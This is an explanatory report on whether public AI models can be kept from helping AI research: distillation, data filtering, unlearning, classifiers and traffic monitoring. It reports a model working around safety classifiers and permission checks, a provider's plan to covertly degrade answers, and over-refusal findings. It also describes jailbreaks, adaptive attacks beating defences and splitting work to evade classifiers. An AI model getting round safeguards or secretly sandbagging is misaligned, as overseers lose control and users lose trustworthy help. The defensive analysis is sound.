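Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese AI development. She inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation provides at least some benefit, but thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the gain from a campaign is "difficult to measure from the outside" and probably depends on the skill in question, the student model's design and how well the developer can use the data.

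Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert explains as a habit picked up from training on Claude's text. This is evidence of distillation, but a model could pick up the habit without gaining much ability. High benchmark scores are also weak evidence of a large gain, since a student model may match its teacher on a short test but fall behind on long tasks.

Tracing another model's influence is hard even with full access to a developer's records. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert imagines a developer who uses a GPT model to create training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The program processes a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the results. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT. The developer could truthfully say that it was never trained on a GPT answer, even though GPT's outputs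 were used to train the program that produced all of its data.

The most direct evidence would be an ablation, in which a developer trains the same base model twice, once with the other model's outputs and once without, and then gives both versions the same reinforcement learning. A large gap between the two on unfamiliar and long tasks would support the agencies' view. If the gap shrank to almost nothing after reinforcement learning, that would support Lambert's. Raoof and colleagues needed only 160 GPU-hours for each small training run, so ablations are affordable at that size. They would be very expensive at the size of Kimi K3, and a company accused of breaking a provider's terms has little reason to publish one.

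Having developers disclose their training data would be cheaper. They would have to say which model generated each part, when, and at which stage they used it. Even open developers currently reveal little of this. Raoof and colleagues note that the paper on DeepSeek's V4, whose weights are public, has more than 50 pages of technical detail but only two paragraphs on the model's training data.

Cutting off access would also help show how much these companies rely on distillation. If it is the core of their strategy, their next models should fall further behind American ones, particularly in skills that only American models have. If Xu is right, the independent companies would slip for a while and then recover. The results would be hard to interpret, because a company could keep training on answers it had already collected or switch to a Chinese teacher model. GLM-4.7's success as a teacher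 suggests that a company might lose little by switching.

### Does a student inherit the teacher's refusals?

A student model usually doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests from its teacher, at least without a deliberate effort by the developer. Developers normally remove refusals when they filter the teacher's outputs, so the student trains almost entirely on helpful answers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tested this with Meditron-7B, a medical model, as the teacher and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 as the student. The teacher itself gave unsafe answers to 33 of 50 harmful medical prompts. The student gave unsafe answers to 23 before distillation and 43 after.

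Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training on safe examples doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became easier to jailbreak after training on a teacher's safe responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

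Distillation can also make a model safer in some ways. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. Under one kind of attack, the distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. But the distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, which the ordinary models almost never refused.

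A student model can pick up some of its teacher's attitudes even when nobody intends it. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students trained on two versions of the same teacher and found that students of the version more accepting of harm avoided harm less. Filtering the data and rewriting the responses didn't remove the difference. However, a student could pick up some of its teacher's caution about harm and still not reliably refuse dangerous requests.

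A developer can pass a teacher model's refusals on to a student if it wants to. *SafeSteer* (2026) altered a teacher's internal workings so that it refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless instructions. The student models that learned from it became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. This required an intent to make the student refuse, and control of the teacher, which a customer of a served model doesn't have.

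Most of these results come from small models, and the researchers often used other models to judge which answers were unsafe. A large company would normally add its own safety training after distillation, so the student's refusals would reflect that company's choices rather than the original provider's. If a provider trained its model to refuse to help with AI research, a rival could probably distil the model's general programming ability and get a student that helps with AI research anyway.

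## Could a public model be built without the ability to do AI research?

Plan A calls for public models that are bad at AI research and good at almost everything else. A provider could try to build one in three ways. It could keep its strongest models for vetted customers and serve everyone else a weaker one. It could leave texts about AI research out of the public model's training data. Or it could train the model on everything and remove the ability afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.

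Serving a weak enough model is certain to work, but the public then loses the stronger model's other abilities too. The two selective methods have done well in experiments on biology and a few other subjects. There seems to be no published experiment with them on machine learning itself, so any claim that they would work for AI research is an inference from those subjects.

### A weaker model for the public

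Under a rule like Plan A's, a provider would test each new model on research tasks, such as speeding up a small training run or repeating a published experiment. It would offer models that scored above a set level only to customers who had proved their identity and explained what they would use the model for. Everyone else would get the best model that scored below that level.

Providers already restrict some releases, which shows that they can sort their customers and offer them different things. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the public, though METR was able to test a preview. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ordinary subscribers would get GPT-6 Astra, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios reported that OpenAI would give the full cyber features only to a small group of testers. Astra is an example of refusal, because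 the public version still has its hacking ability.

These cases are weaker evidence about AI research. The people with a good reason to want hacking tools are mostly security specialists, and a provider can check whether someone works for a security company. Vetting everyone with a good reason to want help with machine learning would be a much bigger job, because universities, banks, hospitals and thousands of start-ups all train or adapt models. The vetting would also have to catch impostors. By Anthropic's count, the companies that distilled Claude used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's restriction leaves Astra's ordinary programming help available to the public. Anthropic did withhold Mythos's research help, but only by withholding the whole model.

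*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes serving the public a weaker model as a coarse trade-off, since a customer gets either all of a model's abilities or a model that is worse at everything. Going by METR's measurements, if Anthropic still served the public only its early-2025 model, outsiders would have help with tasks that take a person about an hour, instead of 16 hours or more. This would certainly hinder a covert AI project, but it would also give chemists and accountants less help with their work.

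### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the collection contains nothing on a subject, the model has little chance to learn it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first had a language model draw up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A program then searched the training data for these terms and let through the documents that contained too few of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, scored the rest and removed those above a threshold. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught.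 The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered data. They tested them with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that hides the possible answers. Their general abilities did not appear to decline.

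The filtered models also gained fairly little of the missing biology knowledge when the team trained them on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. Customers of a served model can't normally retrain it, so this attack is less of a concern there than with open-weight models. But the result suggests that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge, in which case no prompt could bring it out.

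For AI research, it matters more whether a filter can remove one subject without removing related ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of a biology article that contained a few medical sentences. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

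These results depend on good filters, which are hard to make. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *DETER* (2026), which adds repeated rounds of suppression during pretraining, starts from the same problem that removing more of the unwanted subject also removes more of the abilities the developer wants to keep. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because a developer finds out what a filter did only after training a model on the filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive and error-prone.

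### Removing the ability afterwards

Unlearning starts with a finished model, which makes it much cheaper to try. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) proposed that providers of closed models use it to remove hazardous knowledge before they serve a model to the public. In one simple version, the developer collects examples of what the model should lose and examples of what it should keep, and then adjusts the weights to minimise

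$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where each $L$ on the right measures the model's prediction error on one set of examples. The minus sign makes the model worse at the first set, while the second term keeps it good at the rest.

A model trained to behave as if it lacks an ability usually still has it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a small model trained on English and Korean. They trained it to copy another model that had never seen Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. Then they trained both models on some Korean. The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the other learned it, so matching the other model's behaviour hadn't removed the ability.

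Their remedy was distillation. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, on the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model picked up the abilities they wanted to keep, and relearned the others much more slowly. Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper method:

1. Use ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability.
2. Make a copy of the model and damage it by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
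3. Train the damaged copy on the outputs of the undamaged one until it works again.

More damage in the second step meant that the repair took more training and the ability was harder to bring back. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% of the computing power. Only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. The tests covered Korean, multiplication and division, and the WMDP questions on weapons. Providers that already distil their large models into cheaper public ones could add an unlearning step before distilling.

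### Keeping the knowledge in a part that comes off

A provider that removes the ability to do AI research from its only model can't use that model for its own AI research. Anthropic, whose model writes most of the company's code, would be unlikely to accept that. A provider could train one model with the ability and another without it, but Anthropic points out that training a separate frontier model for each combination of abilities would be prohibitively expensive. Several groups have therefore tried to confine a model's knowledge of a subject to one part of its network, which the provider can delete from the public version and keep in its own.

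Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of a model's weights for biology. They updated only those weights when training on text labelled as biology, then set them to zero afterwards. In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, this removed the model's knowledge of biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did, though training on general knowledge became about 6% less efficient. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning.

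Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that few people use. They gave a model with 800 million weights a small removable module for each subject. The main training data came to 16 billion tokens, and each subject had about 40 million. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of its subject nearly as well as never training on it, and hardly changed performance on general text. Any combination of the four modules can be deleted, so a single training run gives sixteen versions of the model. When the team removed the labels from half of the data in another test, the modules isolated the subjects better than filtering did. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

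These modules have to be there from the start of training, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, developed a way to add them to an existing model if it is a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The team added new experts, trained the model to move hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge into them, and then deleted them. In a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this lowered the score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48 points and changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than three points.

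The team then put the new experts back, gave the whole model 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, and deleted them again. The stripped model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32% to 43%. With the best of nine older unlearning methods, the same training raised the score from 44% to 78%, close to the original model's 83%. A provider would finish its own model this way, training it with the experts in place and then deleting them. An outsider who retrained the stripped version might recover more of the biology, because all the new learning would go into the parts that remain.

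### Can AI research be separated from everything else?

The experiments removed subjects that have their own vocabulary and that most customers never need. AI research, by contrast, draws heavily on programming, mathematics and experimental design. A commenter on *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* argued that something has gone wrong if removing biotechnology knowledge also makes the model lose maths and physics. The danger of losing related skills is greater for AI research, since programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

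*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied whether training on text about AI affects how models behave, is probably the closest anyone has come to filtering out AI as a subject. Its keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as discussing AI, and the models trained without these documents did about as well as the others on general tests. A provider could apparently remove a lot of text about AI without greatly weakening its model's general abilities. However, the filter targeted mentions of AI systems, especially negative ones, and the study wasn't about whether the models could still help train a neural network.

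O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of the documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. AI research involves both. The formula for a particular training method may appear in a few thousand papers, but a model can learn to find bugs from any of millions of programming discussions.

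Filtering a subject out of the training data removes less ability when the subject overlaps heavily with the rest of the data. In one of their smaller experiments, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics, such as stories about a deadline. The filtered model predicted deadline stories as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training. It had evidently learned most of what it needed from other stories. Rathi and Radford's comparable figure for medicine was about 0.01%. AI research probably lies somewhere between the two, although it is sometimes possible to suppress one skill and largely keep a related one. Lee and colleagues suppressed multiplication and division in a small model that could still mostly add and subtract.

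Larger models may also make up for missing texts. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 5 billion weights, the gap between restricted and unrestricted models of the same size grew with model size, but larger restricted models were still better at the missing subjects than smaller ones. A rule that public models must be bad at AI research limits absolute ability, so a provider using the same filter might comply with one model and break the rule with a larger one.

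No experiment has divided a training project into tasks and examined what each one requires, so the following breakdown is a rough judgement.

Preparing training data is mostly ordinary software engineering. Someone has to download web pages, strip out menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, and store the result where hundreds of machines can read it. A search company needs much the same code. Deciding which texts to include, and in what proportions, takes specialised knowledge, but a model without that knowledge could still build the whole pipeline.

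Choosing an optimiser is much more specialised. The optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. Filtering would probably remove a good deal of this knowledge. But a project needs very little of it, because researchers publish settings that work. For example, Rathi and Radford use a single sentence to name their optimiser and their rule for adjusting it to larger models.

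A filtered model would probably be least useful for splitting the training across many machines. Engineers use special methods to divide a neural network between chips so that few sit idle, and a model that had never read about these methods would have to work them out from general principles. It could still help when something broke. The engineer in the earlier example, whose training run stalled every night, needed someone to read the logs and find the faulty machine, which is a common task in any large data centre.

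Interpreting experimental results means judging, for example, whether a 1% improvement is real and whether it would last in a model a hundred times larger. This takes statistics, a feel for experiments and some experience of how training runs behave. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly at this sort of judgement even without any filtering, so for now there may not be much of this ability to remove.

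If this is roughly right, filtering would remove the knowledge that a covert project's own researchers are most likely to have already. They lack labour, most of which is programming. A filter would hinder amateurs more, because they don't know which optimiser to use or how to split up a model. To hinder experts, a provider would have to weaken the model's general programming ability, and then it might as well serve a weaker model. Filtering could hinder experts more if models begin to run whole research projects themselves, because the models would then have to supply the specialised judgement too.

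### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

A customer can also give the model what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model write 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, then tested their own models on them with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Served models can often search the web or read attached files, so a customer may not have to find the passage. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that testing a model alone can't yet show that knowledge is gone from a system with search, memory and later updates.

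This test was easy because each passage contained the answer and a non-expert could have found it. Building a training system from a pasted research paper is much harder, and a model that had never read about neural networks might misunderstand the paper or miss what it leaves unstated. Nobody has measured how much this would hinder the model.

O'Brien and colleagues offer some reassurance about biology, where the model adds little because a person who can find the dangerous passage could read it themselves. This doesn't hold for AI research, because a covert project's scientists may fully understand a new training method and still want a model to write and debug the thousands of lines of code the method requires.

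A provider could add a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that forbidden subjects disrupt its internal processing. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. The safeguard failed when the team both put the answer in the prompt and retrained the model, but customers of a served model usually can't retrain it. A model with circuit breaking applied to machine learning couldn't explain a paper on neural networks to a student, or to a regulator trying to enforce the ban.

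O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a provider could make use of the weakness by serving the same filtered model to everyone and giving trusted customers access to a database of the missing knowledge. This might work for hazardous biology if the provider could keep the database private. It would do little to restrict AI research, because most of the papers are free online and, under Plan A, most new ones would be too.

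## Can a model be made to refuse AI research help reliably?

A served model that can do AI research can still refuse to do it for outsiders. This has one advantage over filtering the training data. A model trained on filtered data could still debug a stalled training run, whereas a safeguard could recognise from the logs that someone is training a large model and block the answer. But the model still has the ability, so anyone who gets past the safeguard can use all of it.

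### Training the model to decline, or checking its text

The first method is to train the model itself to refuse. The developer collects requests that the model should refuse and similar ones that it should answer, then trains it on suitable responses to both. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the model can still help with the acceptable part of a mixed request. But the same network has to follow users' instructions and resist some of them, so a persuasive user may get it to answer a request it should refuse.

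Anthropic sells its strongest model in two versions with identical weights. Claude Fable, which is for everyone, has more safeguards than Claude Mythos, which is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says that Mythos is somewhat more ready than Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model, to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. This would matter a great deal under a ban on unlicensed AI research, because the same request would be legal or illegal depending on who made it.

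The second method uses classifiers, separate models that estimate how likely text is to be forbidden. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes two classifiers, one that checks the request and one that checks the answer as the main model writes it. The developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used it to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

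A classifier can also read the main model's activations, the numbers that its network computes on the way to each token. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, and the developer learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed $h$.

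Classifiers are a more natural way to block help with AI research than refusals trained into the weights, because a provider can switch off a classifier for its own staff but not a trained refusal.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer uses Anthropic's API to ask Claude Fable 5.1 for software that splits the training of a language model across thousands of chips. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distributed training infrastructure among the few AI development tasks that its classifiers are meant to stop. According to that page and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the request would go through these steps:

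1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model will read, including earlier messages, attached files and search results.
2. If they flag it straight away, the customer gets an empty response marked as a refusal. A label, "frontier_llm", gives the reason.
3. If they don't, the model starts to answer. It may still decline because of its own training, which is separate from the classifiers.
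4. The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells customers to treat the unfinished text as incomplete and discard it.
5. The customer can send the request to a weaker Claude model, or set up the API to do this automatically. Anthropic's apps do it by default and tell the user which model answered.

Anthropic charges for the refusal in step 2. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and someone who tried thousands of wordings would have to pay for each one. An early refusal on cybersecurity grounds is free, because the cybersecurity classifiers block harmless requests more often.

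Requests to write out the model's hidden reasoning, which could help with distillation, get a different label. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these. A customer can still ask for a short explanation of an answer.

### What the best classifiers have achieved

The strongest published results are about weapons and hacking. In automated tests, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added about 24% to the cost of running the model.

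Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a better and cheaper successor. Its classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, so they can catch an answer that would look harmless alone. Cheap classifiers screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones. The average cost of checking an exchange is then

$$c_{\text{cheap}} + f \, c_{\text{expensive}}$$

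where $f$ is the share of exchanges that the cheap classifiers pass on. If a cheap check costs 1% as much as an expensive one and passes on 1.5% of exchanges, the average is 2.5% of the expensive check's cost, or one fortieth. Those inputs are made up, but Perez and Sharma do report a fortyfold saving, partly thanks to linear probes. The comparison is with an expensive classifier of their own that reads every exchange, and not with the 2025 system.

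The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that got good answers to six of the eight would still count as a failed attack by this standard.

Results like these depend on how hard the attackers try. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A high block rate against a fixed list of known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will stop attackers who adapt to it.

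Developers now rely more on testers who can change their approach. For Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

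That testing was about hacking. Anthropic reported no similar tests of the classifiers that cover AI development in its launch announcement, so there is only indirect evidence that they would withstand a determined attacker.

### Why AI research is harder to fence off than weapons

Very few people have a good reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, and the answer is dangerous whoever gets it. A classifier can learn to recognise such an answer from the text alone. But code that loads data onto a chip is the same whether it belongs to a hospital or a covert project, so a classifier can't tell from the code alone which of them is asking.

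Biology lies somewhere in between, and Anthropic's experience with it suggests how a broad restriction would affect legitimate work. The company used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5 it extended the block to most biology and chemistry, because it was no longer sure that the narrow set was enough. It has since refined the safeguards, but said in an August update that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. An equally broad restriction on machine learning would affect every company that trains or adapts a model, and probably much of the ordinary programming around those models.

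Partial failures also matter more with AI research. Someone trying to build a weapon may fail because they are missing one step, so a safeguard that withholds some of the answers can still prevent the harm. AI models speed up research mostly by saving a little time on many tasks. If a safeguard stopped 90% of a covert project's requests, the other 10% would still save work, and the project's engineers could do the rest themselves. They could also tell when the model had given them bad code, whereas a novice often couldn't spot the errors in a weapons recipe. The finding that no attack got answers to all eight questions would be much less reassuring if the questions had been about training a model.

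### Five requests, and where a rule might draw the line

The table ranks five requests from the most ordinary to the most telling. The last column is an inference from Anthropic's short descriptions of its classifiers, not a test result. The classifiers cover work such as pretraining pipelines, distributed training and AI chip design.

| Request | Who might ask | Would Anthropic's classifiers stop it? |
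|---|---|---|
| Fix a data loader that keeps eight chips waiting | Anyone who trains a model | Probably not |
| Adapt an open model with 7 billion weights to a firm's support tickets | Thousands of businesses | Probably not |
| Plan small training runs to predict how a model 100 times larger would perform | Universities, start-ups, large developers | Unclear |
| Write a fast low-level routine for an unusual AI chip | Chip makers, cloud companies, developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips | Probably |
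| Design the reinforcement learning system for a 10,000-chip cluster | A small number of companies and governments | Almost certainly |

A rule based on the number of chips would easily catch the last request as written. But the customer could leave out the number or give a smaller one, and much of the code would be the same. The rule would also let through the third request, which takes few chips, even though a covert project might learn from it how to use all its chips for the next year.

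Model size has a similar problem, because the computing power for a training run depends on the amount of text as well. A common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Training a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow under supervision. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$, well over the draft's cap. A classifier could do this sum if it saw both numbers in a configuration file, but most requests contain neither.

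Refusing requests based on their purpose would match the aim of a ban most closely. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but its classifiers have to go by topic because they can't detect why someone is asking. Under Plan A, whether a request was allowed would depend on whether the work was for a licensed research data centre. An honest researcher and a covert project could both claim that it was, and the model couldn't tell from the prompt whether the claim was true.

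The provider could check the customer instead. Anthropic already lets security and life sciences organisations apply for looser limits, although its help pages for these models describe no such programme for AI research. If regulators issued licences that providers could verify, classifiers could block the last three requests in the table for anyone without one. A student without a licence who wanted to learn how large models are trained would also be refused, but checking licences seems more workable than looking for wording that only a covert project would use.

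### Work in small pieces, and sessions that last for hours

People working on a covert project can ask for help with a reinforcement learning system one piece at a time. Much of this work consists of tasks like the first one in the table, and a classifier that checks only one of them has little basis for blocking it. Judging answers in the context of a conversation doesn't help if the related requests are in other conversations or come from other accounts.

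Splitting a project into harmless-looking requests takes skill, because someone has to know what the pieces are and how to put them together. That may be the hardest part for an amateur trying to make a weapon, but AI engineers divide up work every day. The more specialised pieces would still look suspicious, though the project's own experts could write those themselves. A provider needs records covering many requests to connect the harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks split up in this way.

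Agents pose a different difficulty because signs of prohibited work may appear only after much of the job is done. Suppose a customer asks an agent to tidy up a large collection of code and make its tests pass. The agent spends three hours renaming files and fixing small bugs, then opens a configuration file for a training run on 10,000 chips. Anthropic's classifiers check what the model reads as well as what the user types, so they could stop the session then, but the customer would already have three hours of work. If the system instead hands the rest to a weaker model, the job continues with somewhat worse help.

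A classifier that reads everything can also make the opposite mistake and block harmless work. If an engineer asks an agent to change a web page in her company's shared code, and the agent comes across a file about distributed training on the way, the classifier might block her because of that file. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor in severe cases where the danger "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". Long sessions call for this kind of ability, but the overview describes dangerous requests in general, and a forbidden training project may be harder to recognise.

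An agent may get around a safeguard without its user asking. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These and a few related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, though an agent that works for many hours produces many responses.

### How often harmless requests get refused

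A low error rate for each request can add up over a long session. If a classifier wrongly stopped 0.05% of exchanges, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop in 500 exchanges would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{500} \approx 22\%$$

In practice, errors tend to cluster, so some customers would run into them constantly while most would never see one. In Anthropic's early figures for Fable 5, fewer than 5% of sessions had any request fall back to the weaker model. That figure includes both justified and mistaken fallbacks.

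Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger its "frontier_llm" classifiers, but says it measures few such errors. Most of the people it refuses could still be harmless, because so few customers are developing frontier models.

Stating a good purpose may not help an innocent user. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment in which four models were asked to rewrite 100 harmful questions from a standard test set, given with their context, as safe questions of the same length and technical level. The author ran the set three times and compared the results with and without the phrase "for AI safety research". With the phrase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave worse or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task.

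The experiment covered one kind of task, and developers have since replaced all four models. Every prompt also contained a harmful question, so the models weren't refusing AI research as such. They may have learned that people who try to get around safeguards often claim to be doing research. Newer models seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Still, the result is a reason to avoid rules that rely on what users say about their purpose, since honest researchers would mention AI research more often than people with something to hide.

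### What providers do in late 2026

Anthropic has openly restricted help with AI research since June 2026, after first trying to do so secretly. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, the model's system card said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which cites recent models' ability to speed up their own development as the reason. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

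Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that many were angry about the secrecy, since a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and mistake it for the model's best effort. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said the limits would hold back people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Howard's objection would be weaker under something like Plan A, where the provider's own research would also be limited and inspected.

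Anthropic apologised and made the refusals visible. It explained, in a passage Willison also quotes, that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for gaps, and that this takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The company warned that the change might cause more false positives for a while.

This argument has some merit, because a clear refusal shows a covert project roughly where the boundary is, whereas a subtly worse answer may waste weeks of its time. But a university group that the classifier has flagged by mistake may lose weeks too, and it couldn't complain about a restriction it didn't know about. Visible refusals let customers report mistakes, and Anthropic needs those reports to make the classifiers more precise.

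Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 now describes the visible version. Its stated aim is to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. This is much narrower than making a public model bad at AI research, and a covert project could still get help with most of its ordinary engineering.

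Even the narrow restriction has a large gap. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers for AI development, and any request they block goes to Opus 5, which has none. Anthropic judges Opus 5 to be about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. So when the company released Opus 5 on July 24, it gave outsiders roughly the level of help that it had begun to restrict about six weeks earlier, on June 9. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 may still withhold whatever help those newer models could give beyond what Opus 5 can.

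In its published account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, adding further protections against misuse, and using monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. None of these measures specifically limits AI research. Like Anthropic, OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, but the contract doesn't stop a model from answering. If one company's model refuses to design a training cluster and another's equally strong model agrees, the refusal hinders a covert project very little, so a legal ban would have to apply to every provider with a model of that strength.

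## Can a provider find large-scale training work by reading its traffic?

A covert project can split its work into ordinary-looking requests, but a provider that keeps records can link them later. There seem to be no published results on finding large training runs through passive monitoring, which leaves customers' answers unchanged. The available evidence comes from monitoring for other kinds of misuse and from experiments on chips.

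### From one session to a suspicious organisation

A provider could do the work in four steps:

1. It takes a sample of conversations and agent sessions, including the files and error messages that the model read.
2. A small model scores each of them for signs of a large training run.
3. The provider adds up the scores for each account over several weeks, and then for groups of accounts that share an employer, a payment card or a collection of code.
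4. Human reviewers read the text behind the highest totals.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, including reading AI models' traffic. Scher works at MIRI, which drafted the treaty described earlier. He thinks automated review of code and model traffic would be the best way to check organisations that work openly on subjects close to the banned research. The software could report only what is relevant to the ban and involve a person only when necessary.

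The third step matters most, because a single question about training software is very weak evidence. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) supports judging traffic in bulk. Its detector looks for customers trying to copy a model by comparing whole batches of queries with normal traffic. In tests on 14 pairings of attack and normal queries, it caught most attacks with almost no false alarms. A covert project's engineers would probably be harder to spot, since they would ask much the same things as other engineers.

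### Why scale shows up in code

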